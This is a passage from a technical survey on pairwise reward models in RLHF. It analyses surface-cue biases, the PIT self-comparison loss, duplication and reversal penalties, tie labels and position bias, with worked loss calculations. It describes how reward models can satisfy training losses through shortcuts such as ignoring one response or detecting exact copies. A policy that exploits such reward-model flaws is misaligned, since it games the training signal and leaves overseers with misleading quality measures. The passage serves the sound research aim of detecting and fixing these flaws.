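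### Edited responses and reweighted pairs

The direct remedy for a surface cue is to add training pairs in which the response with the cue loses. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither response had the cue and asked GPT-4o to add it to the worse one. Further training on these pairs cut the reward models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% and hardly changed their RewardBench scores. Disagreement fell most for vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1 points), and by only 3.4 points for length. It rose by about four points each for lists and flattery, because the models had not favoured those cues more than people did and the new pairs overcorrected.

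The remedy also works only for cues the developer thinks of. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of FsfairX that other researchers had retrained to remove several known biases, but not format bias. Its preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the original pairs and changes their weights. It uses simple rules to strip formatting, repetition and stock phrases from the better response of each pair, and measures during training how much this changes the margin and whether it reverses the ranking. The more sensitive the pair, the lower its weight in the Bradley-Terry loss, down to a minimum of 0.1. This reduces the influence of pairs that the model ranks correctly for superficial reasons.

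On the hard part of RM-Bench, another test of reward models, the method raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter model. Guessing would score 50%, so the smaller model did worse than chance after ordinary training and only matched chance with the method. Accuracy on the easy part stayed at about 91%.

When Liu and colleagues computed the sensitivities only once, before training, accuracy on the hard part fell to 38.5%, lower than with no reweighting. Recalculating them frequently gave the best results. This supports the view that a model comes to depend on a cue during training, so a developer cannot reliably identify the harmful pairs in advance from the data alone.

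Liu and colleagues also trained on the edited responses as additional preference pairs, which reduced the benefit. This result is consistent with the success of Bharadwaj and colleagues, who added cues to the worse response instead of removing them from the better one and measured the targeted biases directly.

### Wrong features and unused inputs

Favouring long answers and ignoring the second response are separate faults, and a reward model can have either one without the other. Suppose that r(y1, y2) = f(y1) and that f measures quality perfectly. Changes to length or formatting would not change the score, so the model would pass all the tests with edited responses, but it would not estimate the reward gap because it ignores y2. A model that subtracts the word count of y2 from that of y1 uses both responses but relies on the wrong feature, length.

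The two faults also affect the loss differently. If a model relies on length, learning to judge accuracy as well would reduce its loss on pairs where the longer answer is worse, so adding more of these pairs or giving them more weight can help. But if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model that already scores the first response correctly cannot reduce the difference loss by using the second. Weighting each pair's loss, as NormBT and DynaCF do, does not change this.

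How quickly a network learns from each response may then affect which of the tied solutions it reaches. Suppose that r(y1, y2) = 3a·f(y1) − b·f(y2), so that the first response has three times as much effect per unit of its coefficient. That could happen if the model computes its score from the last token and the first response sits closer to it, as in the input format of Wang and colleagues. The margin is (3a + b)(f(w) − f(l)). As in the length and accuracy example, one coefficient grows three times as fast as the other, here a compared with b, so the score ends up proportional to 0.9f(y1) − 0.1f(y2). This is the α = 0.9 model from the earlier family, which largely ignores the second response.

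If the model learns from both responses at equal speeds, the same calculation gives α = ½ and a correct comparison. Real networks may be less balanced, since those of Wu and colleagues could favour one of two identical inputs. Wang and colleagues did not measure how fast their model learned from each response, so unequal learning speed is only a possible explanation of its failure. The difference loss cannot correct the imbalance, whatever its cause, so a developer has to add another constraint.

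## Adding comparisons of a response with itself to the ranking loss

The reward gap between a response and itself is zero, so no annotator has to label it. A model that ignores the second response cannot reflect this, because it gives "Six minutes, then put it in cold water" the same score whether that response is compared with a worse answer or with itself. Wang and colleagues fixed this in their reward model by having it score each response against itself during training.

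### The PIT reward model

Wang and colleagues' method, PIT (short for "ImPlicit Self-ImprovemenT"), trains a policy to revise existing answers. The policy learns what counts as better from preference pairs, so nobody has to write out the criteria.

The reward model's input gives the prompt, then y2 after a marker meaning "candidate", then y1 after a marker meaning "improved". The policy's input has the same layout but ends at the "improved" marker, where the policy begins its answer, so the reward model reads the policy's input and output as one continuous sequence. Both models started from PaLM 2 Bison, a Google language model. The researchers used a third of each dataset for fine-tuning, a third for the reward model and a third for reinforcement learning.

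A preference pair gives four possible inputs, because either response can fill either slot. If r measures the reward gap, r(w, l) is positive, r(l, w) is negative, and the self-scores r(w, w) and r(l, l) are both zero. This gives the ordering that Wang and colleagues wanted:

r(w, l) ≥ r(w, w) ≈ r(l, l) ≥ r(l, w).

Four scores form six pairs. The PIT loss has a term for five of them:

L = −log σ(r(w, l) − r(w, w))
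 − log σ(r(w, l) − r(l, l))
 − log σ(r(w, l) − r(l, w))
 − log σ(r(w, w) − r(l, w))
 − log σ(r(l, l) − r(l, w)).

The term with r(w, l) − r(l, w) is the difference loss, which allowed the shortcut. The other four terms each contain one self-score. The loss has no term that compares r(w, w) with r(l, l), because these two scores should be equal and a term of this form can only push one score above another.

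### What the self-comparisons add

The difference loss compares two inputs with the responses swapped, so a model can satisfy it by using either response alone. Each self-comparison term compares two inputs that differ in only one slot. The inputs (w, l) and (w, w) have the same first response, so their scores can differ only if the model uses the second. The same is true of (l, l) and (l, w). If the model ignores the second response, y2, both score differences are zero, and each of these two terms equals −log σ(0) = ln 2. The total loss then cannot fall below 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, however well the model scores single responses.

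The other two self-comparison terms keep the second response fixed and change the first. They compare r(w, l) with r(l, l), and r(w, w) with r(l, w), so a model that ignores y1 also has a loss of at least 1.39.

Suppose a scoring function f rates w two points above l. The table gives the difference inside each term for three models: one that returns the true gap f(y1) − f(y2), one that returns f(y1), and one that returns −f(y2).

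| Scores compared | True gap | First response only | Second response only |
|---|---|---|---|
| r(w, l) − r(w, w) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| r(w, l) − r(l, l) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| r(w, l) − r(l, w) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| r(w, w) − r(l, w) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| r(l, l) − r(l, w) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total loss | 0.53 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

A difference of 2 adds 0.13 to the loss, a difference of 4 adds 0.02 and a difference of 0 adds 0.69, which gives the totals in the last row. A model that returns the true gap can have a lower loss than the shortcut even when the gap is small. For the two egg answers, with scores of 1.5 and 0.5, its loss is 1.38, which is slightly below the lowest loss the shortcut can reach with any scores and well below the shortcut's loss of 2.33 with these scores.

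Splitting r into two parts shows why this works. The score r(w, l) is S + A and r(l, w) is S − A, where A changes sign when the responses swap places and S does not. The difference loss makes A large but does not constrain S. The self-comparison terms require both self-scores to lie between S − A and S + A. Under the shortcut, r(w, w) = f(w) = S + A and r(l, l) = f(l) = S − A, so the self-scores lie at the two ends of this range. Training pushes them inwards, which it can do only by making the model's score depend on y2.

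The self-comparison terms don't require preferences to fit on a single scale. If annotators prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, a relational model can return 5 for each preferred order, −5 for each reverse order and 0 for each self-comparison. Its loss is then about 0.03 per pair.

#### The effect on learning speed

Under the difference loss, a large margin from the first response (y1) shrinks the pair's weight, so the model learns little from the second (y2). In the PIT loss, two terms depend on y2 alone. Their weights stay near 0.5 until y2 starts to affect the score, however large the margin from y1 has become.

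In the earlier example of unequal learning speeds, the first response supplied 90% of the margin under the difference loss. Suppose f(w) − f(l) is 1 and the same model, r(y1, y2) = 3a·f(y1) − b·f(y2), is trained with the PIT loss instead. When the second response contributes 4 to the margin, the first contributes about 6.3, or 61% of the total. With more training, the first response's share falls slowly towards half. If unequal speed caused the failure that Wang and colleagues saw, the new terms would have corrected most of it.

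### Solutions that the loss still allows

#### A shared offset

Every term in the PIT loss is a difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding 5 to all the scores for a prompt changes none of the terms, so the loss does not make the self-score zero or even determine its sign. The offset can also vary from one prompt to the next.

Wang and colleagues observed that their trained model gave negative scores to pairs of identical responses. They interpret this as a penalty on a policy that repeats the answer it was supposed to improve. Such a penalty may be useful, but their loss does not require it, because adding a constant to every score would leave the loss unchanged and could make the model reward repetition. A single positive score from a PIT model is therefore weak evidence that y1 is better than y2. The model's offset did not affect their accuracy figures, because they compared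 the scores from both orders.

#### Unequal use of the two responses

The loss rules out a model that ignores y2 completely, but it is more lenient towards one that nearly does. Take the model 0.9f(y1) − 0.1f(y2), with f(w) = 2 and f(l) = −2. It gives

r(w, l) = 2, r(w, w) = 1.6, r(l, l) = −1.6 and r(l, w) = −2.

The scores are in the right order, but the self-scores are far from equal, and the loss is 1.10. A model that weights both responses equally has the same r(w, l) and r(l, w), but its self-scores are zero and its loss is only 0.53 at this scale. If every score is ten times larger, though, the smallest difference in any term is 4 and the lopsided model's loss falls to 0.04. Equal weights can then reduce the loss very little, even though the lopsided model now gives a good response compared with itself a score of 16 and a bad one a score of −16.

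Scores can grow this large only if the model becomes almost certain of every label. Real annotators often disagree. Suppose that 73% of them prefer w, and that the model learns this proportion instead of memorising individual labels. The expected loss is then lowest when r(w, l) is about 0.77, r(l, w) is about −0.77 and both self-scores are zero, apart from a shared offset. Disagreement thus keeps the scores moderate and the self-scores equal, while memorisation removes this pressure. (The log-odds of that preference are 1, so a PIT score is a compressed version of the Bradley-Terry gap. The ranking of responses is unaffected.)

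#### The copy detector

A copy detector uses the second response only to check whether it is identical to the first. Let it return

r(y1, y2) = 0 if the responses are identical, and f(y1) otherwise,

where f is positive for w and negative for l. With f(w) = 2 and f(l) = −2, its four scores are 2, 0, 0 and −2. These are exactly the scores of the model that returns a true gap of 2, and so the loss is the same, 0.53. Larger values of f bring all five terms as close to zero as the developer likes. The model satisfies the whole ordering, including the approximate equality of the self-scores, and still has no information about how good y2 is.

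Substituting these scores into the PIT loss gives

L = 2[−log σ(f(w)) − log σ(−f(l))] − log σ(f(w) − f(l)).

The term in brackets is the classification loss that a model can minimise by sorting single responses into winners and losers. The self-comparisons were meant to make the model compare each response with y2, but for a copy detector they only set zero as the score that winners must exceed and losers must fall below. A copy detector is consistent with typical preference data because each response appears in only one pair.

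Nobody knows how often training produces a model that relies on detecting exact matches. The possibility should be taken seriously because finding an exact match is much easier than judging which of two answers is more helpful. Half of the training inputs are also exact copies, so the cue is frequent and completely reliable. However, as with the classification loss, a model that learns general patterns instead of memorising can still lower its loss by examining the content of y2.

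Near-copies would show whether a reward model is a copy detector. For example, the true gap between "Six minutes, then put it in cold water" and "Six minutes, then place it in cold water" is almost zero. Because the two are not identical, a copy detector returns about 2 in either order, as if each answer were clearly better than the other. For two almost identical bad answers, it would return about −2 in either order. PIT's training data for the reward model contains exact copies and ordinary pairs but no deliberate near-copies, which a policy that revises drafts could easily produce.

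Ranking a third response would expose a copy detector during training. Suppose annotators rank a above b and b above c, and the developer applies the PIT loss to all three pairs. The pair (a, b) pushes r(b, a) below r(b, b) because b is the worse response, while (b, c) pushes r(b, c) above r(b, b) because b is the better one. A copy detector cannot satisfy both, because it gives r(b, a) and r(b, c) the same value, f(b). If all self-scores, such as r(b, b), are fixed at zero, its average loss over the three pairs cannot fall below 0.92. Even if each response can have a different self-score, the loss cannot fall below 0.46. A model that returns the true gap can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

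Ranking extra responses does not help under the difference loss alone, but combined with self-comparisons it rules out both the shortcut and the copy detector. Wang and colleagues used human preference data with two responses per prompt, so this conflict never arose within a prompt.

### The cost of four inputs

The difference loss requires two scores for each preference pair, r(w, l) and r(l, w). The PIT loss also requires r(w, w) and r(l, l), which roughly doubles the computation in training. It needs no new labels or responses.

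Wang and colleagues limited the prompt, the reference response and the output to 512 tokens each for their policies, and dropped longer examples. At the maximum lengths, a reward model would process four inputs of 1,536 tokens, or 6,144 tokens per preference pair. A pointwise model would process 2,048, since it needs only the prompt with each response. All four inputs begin with the prompt. Because y2 comes before y1, (w, l) and (l, l) also share the response that follows it, as do (w, w) and (l, w). In a network where tokens attend only to earlier text, a developer could process each shared beginning once, which would cut the total to 3,584 tokens.

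The extra cost ends with training, since a finished PIT model needs only one call to score a response against a reference.

### Accuracy against a pointwise model

Wang and colleagues compared the PIT reward model with a pointwise model on three datasets. The first is the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which contains conversations with an AI assistant. The second, from OpenAI, contains summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers made the third with PaLM 2 Unicorn, a larger Google model, to test whether a response follows several instructions at once.

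Each model judged 128 examples per dataset. The table gives the percentage of judgments that matched the labels, with the number of matches and a 95% confidence interval calculated from that number.

| Dataset | PIT reward model | Pointwise model |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 65.63 (84 matches; 57.0 to 73.3) | 65.63 (84 matches; 57.0 to 73.3) |
| Summaries | 72.66 (93 matches; 64.4 to 79.6) | 68.75 (88 matches; 60.3 to 76.1) |
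| Synthetic instructions | 96.09 (123 matches; 91.2 to 98.3) | 87.50 (112 matches; 80.7 to 92.2) |

These are Wilson intervals, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends for small tests. The usual method, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors, makes the intervals too narrow. In the paper's simulations with 100 examples, that method's nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

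The two models tied on HH-RLHF. On summaries, PIT's lead of four percentage points is five examples. Bowyer and colleagues explain that models judging the same examples should be compared example by example. Wang and colleagues published only totals, but these are enough to work out the best case for PIT. If both models judged the same 128 summaries, PIT at best corrected five of the pointwise model's mistakes and made no new ones. Even then, an exact sign test gives a p-value of 0.06, so the lead could easily be chance.

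The lead of 11 examples on the synthetic data is more convincing. The same test gives a p-value between 0.001 and 0.03, depending on how much the two models' mistakes overlap. However, Wang and colleagues chose the version of each reward model that was most accurate on 128 held-out validation examples. If the accuracies in the table were measured on those same examples, all six are somewhat too high.

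Wang and colleagues conclude that the PIT reward model generally does better than the pointwise one. The results support this for the synthetic data, but that dataset is a poor test of whether the model uses the second response. To build it, the researchers had PaLM 2 answer a question, added requirements to the question, and had PaLM 2 answer the new version. They used the new answer as w and the old one as l. In one example, the prompt asks for an advertising slogan partly in HTML, and only the better answer contains HTML. A model can check this from the prompt and a single response, so a copy detector could in principle label every pair correctly.

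The researchers also plotted the model's scores on the synthetic data. The scores followed the intended order, with pairs of identical responses scoring between r(w, l) and r(l, w). This is good evidence that the model no longer ignored y2 entirely, since a model that did would give r(w, w) the same score as r(w, l). But a model that used y2 only to check whether it was identical to y1 would produce the same pattern. To distinguish this from a real comparison, the researchers would have had to replace y2 with a better or worse response that still differed from y1.

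### The missing ablation

PIT was more accurate than the pointwise model on the synthetic data, but this could be because it reads both responses together, because it trains with self-comparisons, or both, since the pointwise model does neither. Separating these effects would require accuracy figures for a pairwise model trained on the same data with the difference loss alone, which Wang and colleagues did not publish for their early version. They do report that a variant with fixed target scores was about five percentage points less accurate than PIT, but both versions included self-comparisons, so that comparison does not measure the effect of self-comparisons.

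Accuracy would be the wrong measure for this experiment, because the self-comparisons could stop the model from ignoring y2 without changing accuracy. A more direct measure would be how much r(y1, y2) changes when y1 stays the same and y2 becomes better or worse.

The later paper *Reward Difference Optimization For Sample Reweighting In Offline RLHF* penalises nonzero self-scores in a similar model, but its ablation removes this penalty together with another one, so it does not isolate the effect of the self-score penalty.

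Georges, Belaid and Rodrigues (2026), in *Efficient Pairwise Difference Learning*, did test self-comparisons separately, though not in reward models. Their classifiers read two rows from a data table and predict whether both belong to the same class. The researchers trained decision trees on nearly 200 datasets, with and without pairs of a row with itself. They measured the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found. Removing the self-pairs left the average F1 score at 0.806 with one way of encoding the two rows and lowered it from 0.810 to 0.809 with another.

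This null result has little bearing on PIT, because the classifiers had no comparable shortcut. Each row appeared in many pairs, some with a row of the same class and some with a row of a different class, so a classifier that used only one row could not have fitted the labels. Both encodings also included the difference between the two rows, so the classifier did not have to learn the comparison. Self-pairs were also much rarer than in PIT, where they make up half of the inputs. A table with 100 rows yields 5,050 pairs when each combination appears once, and only 100 of them, about 2%, are self-pairs.

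## Penalties and target values for self-comparisons

The PIT loss constrains the order of the self-scores but not their values. A developer can instead train the model to return a particular number, usually zero, when the two responses are identical. This target removes the shared offset that the PIT loss allows. The more weight the developer gives it, the more strongly it pushes the model to use the second response.

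### The reward difference model

*Reward Difference Optimization For Sample Reweighting In Offline RLHF* uses a pairwise model to improve offline RLHF, which trains a policy on a fixed set of preference pairs without reinforcement learning. Offline methods usually treat narrow and overwhelming wins alike. To make clear wins count for more, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to estimate the reward gap in each pair and weighted the pair by that estimate, so the estimate's size mattered as well as its sign.

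They trained the model with the classification loss and added two penalties:

r(y, y)², the duplication penalty, and

[r(y1, y2) + r(y2, y1)]², the reversal penalty.

The duplication penalty pulls self-scores towards zero. The reversal penalty pulls the model towards antisymmetry, meaning that swapping the responses reverses the sign of the score. The researchers multiplied both penalties by the same weight, β, and tried 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. For each preference pair, they applied the duplication penalty to one of the two responses, chosen at random.

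They gave two reasons for the penalties: the classification loss alone might need a lot of data, and it might leave the model giving a nonzero score to two identical responses. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they were not trying to repair a model that had ignored one of its inputs.

### What the shortcut costs

Suppose the model ignores y2 and returns c whenever y1 is the better response in its pair and −c whenever it is the worse one. Then r(w, l) + r(l, w) = c − c = 0, so the reversal penalty has no effect. Only the duplication penalty applies, and the loss for one pair is

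ln(1 + e^(−c)) + βc².

A larger c lowers the first term and raises the second. The table gives the best compromise for each β that the researchers tried:

| β | Best c | Classification loss | Weighted penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.18 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | 2.82 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 0.001 | 4.67 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

A model that compares the responses correctly can bring the total close to zero, while guessing gives 0.69. At β = 0.1, the shortcut's total is therefore 59% of the loss from guessing, but at β = 0.001 it is only 4%. Under the PIT loss the figure is 40%, and no weight can lower it.

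The penalty is even weaker when annotators disagree, because uncertain labels keep scores small and the penalty grows with the square of the score. If 73% of annotators prefer w and the model learns this proportion, the shortcut's loss exceeds a correct model's by 0.05 at β = 0.1 and by 0.001 at β = 0.001. The trained model's scores were probably also small. It was right on 62.6% of pairs with an absolute score below 1 and on 97.7% of pairs with an absolute score of 3 or more. Its overall accuracy was 71.5%, so if all these figures come from the same test set, at least 60% of the pairs had an absolute score below 2.

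Any positive β eventually favours equal use of the two responses, but a small one may act too slowly to matter. Let r(y1, y2) = a·f(y1) − b·f(y2), with f(w) = 1 and f(l) = −1. The classification loss raises a and b each at a rate of σ(−(a + b)), and the duplication penalty raises b by a further 2β(a − b). Suppose the model has already learned the shortcut of ignoring y2, with a = 4 and b = 0. The classification loss then raises b at a rate of 0.018. The penalty adds 0.8 to this rate at β = 0.1, which would correct the imbalance quickly, but only 0.008 at β = 0.001.

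The researchers chose β by training loss. If that loss included the penalties, this method would favour weak penalties, because the same scores give a lower loss when β is smaller. The researchers do not report which value they chose, so the duplication penalty may have been strong enough to prevent the shortcut or too weak to have much effect.

#### Making the reversal penalty count

The reversal penalty rules out some versions of the shortcut. If f gives the two egg answers 1.5 and 0.5, the sum is 2 and the penalty is 4 before weighting. The model can avoid the penalty by giving winning and losing responses opposite scores, which is easy when each prompt has only two responses.

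With a third response, u, the model can avoid the penalty only by scoring every response zero, because otherwise f(w) + f(l), f(w) + f(u) and f(l) + f(u) can't all be zero. If f(w) = c and f(l) = −c, the two new pairs add at least 2c² to the penalty, whatever the score of u. The same is true of a copy detector, which uses y2 only to check for an exact match. The reversal penalty needs no label, so a developer could sample u from a language model. The researchers applied the penalty only to their labelled pairs.

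### The effect on accuracy

The researchers trained several models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF conversations and measured how often each chose the response that people preferred:

| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Pairwise, both penalties | 71.5 |
| Pairwise, no penalties | 70.8 |
| Pointwise, one pass through the data | 67.5 |
| Pointwise, three passes | 69.8 |

The test set has about 5,100 dialogues, so the penalties' gain of 0.7 percentage points is about 36 dialogues. The standard error of each accuracy is about 0.6 points. Since both models judged the same dialogues, the appropriate test is McNemar's, which uses only the dialogues where one model is right and the other wrong. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare systems that predict votes between chatbots. A net gain of 36 is significant at the 5% level only if there were fewer than about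 340 such dialogues, or 6.6% of the test set. Two separately trained models that are each wrong on almost 30% of the dialogues could easily differ more often than that. If they differed on 10%, the p-value would be about 0.11.

The gain is therefore only weak evidence that the two penalties together improve accuracy. The researchers say more careful tuning of the weights might give a larger gain. The pairwise model's advantage over the pointwise one is much clearer, at 4.0 points with the penalties and 3.3 without them.

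Other measurements would test the researchers' aims more directly. Measuring accuracy after training on different amounts of data would show whether the penalties reduce how much data the model needs. Comparing the average size of r(y, y) with and without the duplication penalty would show whether the penalty brings scores for identical responses closer to zero.

### Fixed targets in PIT

Before settling on their five-term loss, Wang and colleagues tried giving each comparison a target score. The targets were 1 for r(w, l), 0 for r(l, w) and 0.5 for both self-comparisons, where 0.5 meant that the responses were equally good. Training minimised the squared difference between each score and its target.

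A model that ignores y2 must give r(w, l) and r(w, w) the same score, although their targets are 1 and 0.5. The score that minimizes squared error is their average, 0.75. For r(l, w) and r(l, l), the targets are 0 and 0.5, so the best score is 0.25. All four scores are then off by 0.25, and the mean squared error is 0.0625. This is half the error of a model that always returns 0.5, but a correct model has no error.

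Fixed targets also prevent a model that uses the two responses unequally from reaching a near-zero loss by enlarging its scores. Under the PIT loss, a model that gives y1 nine times the weight of y2 can bring its loss close to zero by multiplying all its scores by a large factor. With fixed targets, its mean squared error cannot fall below 0.049. However, a copy detector can still match all four targets exactly.

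Despite these advantages, the variant was less accurate. It scored about five percentage points lower on 500 held-out examples, or about 25 fewer correct. That difference would be significant under McNemar's test unless there were more than about 160 examples on which only one of the two models was correct. The drop is therefore probably real, though Wang and colleagues give only an approximate figure.

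They suspect that the values 1, 0.5 and 0 do not suit the data. One likely problem is that w gets the same target whether it is slightly or much better than l. Squared error penalises a score of 1.5 for an obvious winner as much as a score of 0.5, which indicates no preference. A logistic loss never penalises a correct ranking for too large a margin.

In the reward difference model, only the self-scores had fixed targets. r(w, l) was free to vary, and accuracy did not fall. This suggests that the fixed targets for pairs of different responses lowered accuracy in PIT. But the two projects used different models and losses, and Wang and colleagues changed the targets and the form of the loss at the same time.

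### Tie labels

A developer can get a similar effect without squared error by treating the self-comparison as an ordinary preference pair with a tie label. The target probability is then 0.5, and the loss is

−½ log σ(r(y, y)) − ½ log σ(−r(y, y)).

With a target probability of 0.5, the cross-entropy loss on a self-comparison is lowest when r(y, y) = 0. For small scores, the loss exceeds this minimum by about r(y, y)²/8, so it acts like a duplication penalty with β = 0.125, slightly above the highest value in the reward difference experiments. For large scores, it grows linearly. If the developer adds one self-comparison for each labelled comparison, the shortcut's best predicted probabilities are again 0.75 for w and 0.25 for l, and its loss is 0.43 higher than that of a correct model.

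Developers first used tie labels in reward modelling for a different purpose, to use comparisons in which annotators had no preference. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment*, report that Nakano and colleagues gave such pairs a target of one half for each response. Other developers discard these pairs. *RENEW* (2026), which trains models to predict how simple puzzle environments will change, compared the two approaches and found small, inconsistent differences.

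Another option is to give ties their own probability. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, adapted two statistical models from 1967 and 1970 to do this in direct preference optimisation (DPO), an offline method that derives a response's score from how much more likely the policy has become to write it. In translation and summarisation, adding tied pairs to the training data reduced quality with ordinary DPO but not with the adapted versions. *Reward Lightning* (2026), on video generation, reports that the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss often gives tied videos sizeable score differences, while a loss with a separate tie outcome brings those differences close to zero.

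#### How a self-comparison differs from a real tie

Two identical responses are certainly equal in quality, but two different responses that annotators call a tie may not be. In three sets of chatbot comparisons, Tang and colleagues found that 30 to 40% of votes were ties. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions, while the closeness of the two chatbots' ratings hardly predicted them. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), however, found more ties between closely matched chatbots, so a tie may be some evidence of equal quality, but it is a noisy label.

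Ties between bad responses are a particular problem because one response may be worse than the other. *SoliReward* (2025), which trains reward models for generated video, therefore penalises score differences only between two good videos. A self-comparison has no such ambiguity and needs no human labelling. By contrast, *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) lacked a human-annotated dataset with ties and describes collecting one as expensive and slow.

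Self-comparisons and real ties also affect training differently. In a pointwise model, subtracting a response's score from itself always gives zero, so a self-comparison has no effect on training. A real tie can have an effect because its responses differ. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) uses ties between equally good responses to reduce a policy's reliance on irrelevant features such as length. In a pairwise model, a self-comparison can correct unequal treatment of the two inputs, but it cannot train the model to ignore length, because both copies are equally long.

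Whether a tie exposes a model that ignores y2 depends on where else its responses appear. Suppose the training data already say that w is better than l, and the developer adds one of the following ties:

| Added tie | Can the shortcut fit all the labels? | Can a copy detector? |
|---|---|---|
| w and w | No | Yes |
| Two new responses that appear in no other pair | Yes | Yes |
| w and an equally good edited version of w | No | No |

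In the second row, the model can give both new responses a score of zero and keep its old scores for w and l. In the third row, w has to score above zero against l and exactly zero against its edited version. A model can meet both targets only by using the content of y2, unless it has memorised the edited text.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, build ties of this third kind, but use them to train policies and pointwise reward models. In one task, a language model had to recommend the better of two hotels. Seven irrelevant details, such as the building's age, were correlated with better hotels in the training data and with worse ones in the test. The researchers made ties by replacing those details in the better hotel's profile. They show that the gradient from a tie is zero if the model already scores both versions equally, and grows with the score difference.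 They therefore selected the ties with the largest differences. Training on 500 of these gave 92.1% accuracy on the reversed test, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties.

The same result explains why self-comparisons cannot correct a copy detector. Its self-scores are all already zero, so self-comparisons produce no gradient. Training on a tie between w and an edited copy of w would still produce a gradient.

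#### Ties between off-topic responses

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) trained a pairwise reward model with artificial ties. They added responses from other prompts to each preference pair. Any response written for the prompt beats an off-topic one, and two off-topic responses tie, with a target of 0.5. They intended this to stop the model from rewarding length and formatting regardless of the prompt.

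The added pairs also conflict with the shortcut because l loses to w but beats an off-topic response, so no single score for l fits both labels under the classification loss. A copy detector has the same problem. Most of this conflict comes from the pairs with a winner, since l never appears in a tie.

Liu and colleagues tested the ties separately by training policies with and without them. The policy trained with ties won 52.49% of comparisons with GPT-4 after a correction for length, against 51.73% for the policy trained without them. On MT-Bench, which scores conversation out of ten, the policy trained with ties scored slightly lower (8.31 against 8.44).

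## Symmetry built into the data or the model

The remedies described so far train a model on comparisons that should end in a tie. Many developers instead use the fact that swapping two responses should reverse the verdict. They train on each pair in both orders, combine the model's outputs for the two orders, or build a network whose verdict always reverses when the order does. Researchers developed most of these methods to reduce position bias, so they may not also stop a model from ignoring a response.

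### Position bias

A pairwise model has position bias if it tends to favour the response in a particular slot, regardless of quality. The simplest check is to compare its accuracy when the better response comes first with its accuracy when the better response comes second. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), on judging generated images, measures the bias as the gap between the two accuracies. In *FormalRewardBench* (2026), a test of models that judge mathematical proofs, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B picked the correct proof 94.9% of the time when it came first and 9.8% of the time when it came second. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 85.0% and 69.7%. GPT-4o favoured the second proof instead.

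*AesRM* (2026), a paper on the aesthetics of generated video, instead counts the pairs on which a model prefers the same position after the two inputs are swapped, which requires no labels. UniRM, a general pairwise reward model, preferred the same position both times on 29.89% of pairs in one benchmark and 10.44% in another.

In the earlier split of the score, A changes sign when the responses swap places and S does not. This happens exactly when S is larger than A in absolute value, because the scores for the two orders, S + A and S − A, then have the same sign. A slight bias can therefore decide a comparison only if it is close. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports this pattern, with position bias strongest when the responses are close in quality.

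A model that ignores the second response also prefers the same slot in both orders on many pairs, but its average position bias can be zero. Suppose r(y1, y2) = f(y1), where a positive score means the first slot wins. If two good answers score 1.5 and 0.5, the first slot wins in both orders. If two bad answers score −0.5 and −1.5, the second slot wins in both orders. On an even mix of such pairs, the model prefers each slot half the time and is equally accurate in both orders, so the accuracy gap is zero, but the count in *AesRM* would be 100%.

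An average preference near 50% is weak evidence that a model is really comparing the two responses. *Writing-Zero* (2025) tracked this average for a pairwise generative reward model. The model at first favoured the second response, and its average preference moved towards 50% during reinforcement learning. The variation in this average between training batches shrank only when the researchers added a weighting to counter the bias.

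### Training on both orders

Swap augmentation does not always remove position bias. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) tested a similar method, randomly reordering the training lists, on models that rank lists of search results. Performance fell sharply from the first input position to the last without the reordering, and still fell, though less, with it.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* describes the output of pairwise models as "highly asymmetric" even after random shuffling. It attributes this to the network, which encodes the position of each token and lets tokens attend only to earlier text. The two slots go through different computations, so the network has to learn from examples to treat them alike. Some models come close to doing this. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* found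 that its own model, Rubric-ARM, remained stable in the tests where RRM-7B's accuracy changed by 46 points with the order. Rubric-ARM's developers randomised the order when they collected rewards for reinforcement learning.

Even perfect stability on the training pairs would not show that a model uses both responses, because the model could achieve it by memorising which responses won and which lost. This also holds when the developer explicitly rewards consistent verdicts, as in some of the surveyed work.

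### Pairwise-RL

*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, an April 2025 paper from ByteDance researchers, combines several of these remedies in a method called Pairwise-RL. Its reward model reads a question and two responses, then answers "yes" or "no" to whether one response is better than the other. The probability of "yes" is the score. The researchers chose this format because pretrained language models can already answer questions in words.

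They trained the model on 261,760 human-labelled pairs, with both orders of each pair in the same batch, and added a consistency penalty:

0.1 × [p(yes | y1, y2) − p(no | y2, y1)]².

Both probabilities estimate the chance that y1 is better, so they should agree. This is the reversal penalty applied to probabilities. A model that ignores y2 can avoid the penalty in the same way, by giving w and l opposite scores.

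The penalty is also mild. A model that answered "yes" with 90% probability to everything would incur a penalty of only 0.064, while its ordinary loss, averaged over the two orders, would be 0.51 higher than the loss from guessing. Training on both orders therefore discourages this behavior much more than the penalty does. The researchers deliberately kept the penalty's weight low to preserve some difference between the two positions.

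During policy training, the reward is the average of the two estimates:

R(y1, y2) = ½[p(yes | y1, y2) + p(no | y2, y1)].

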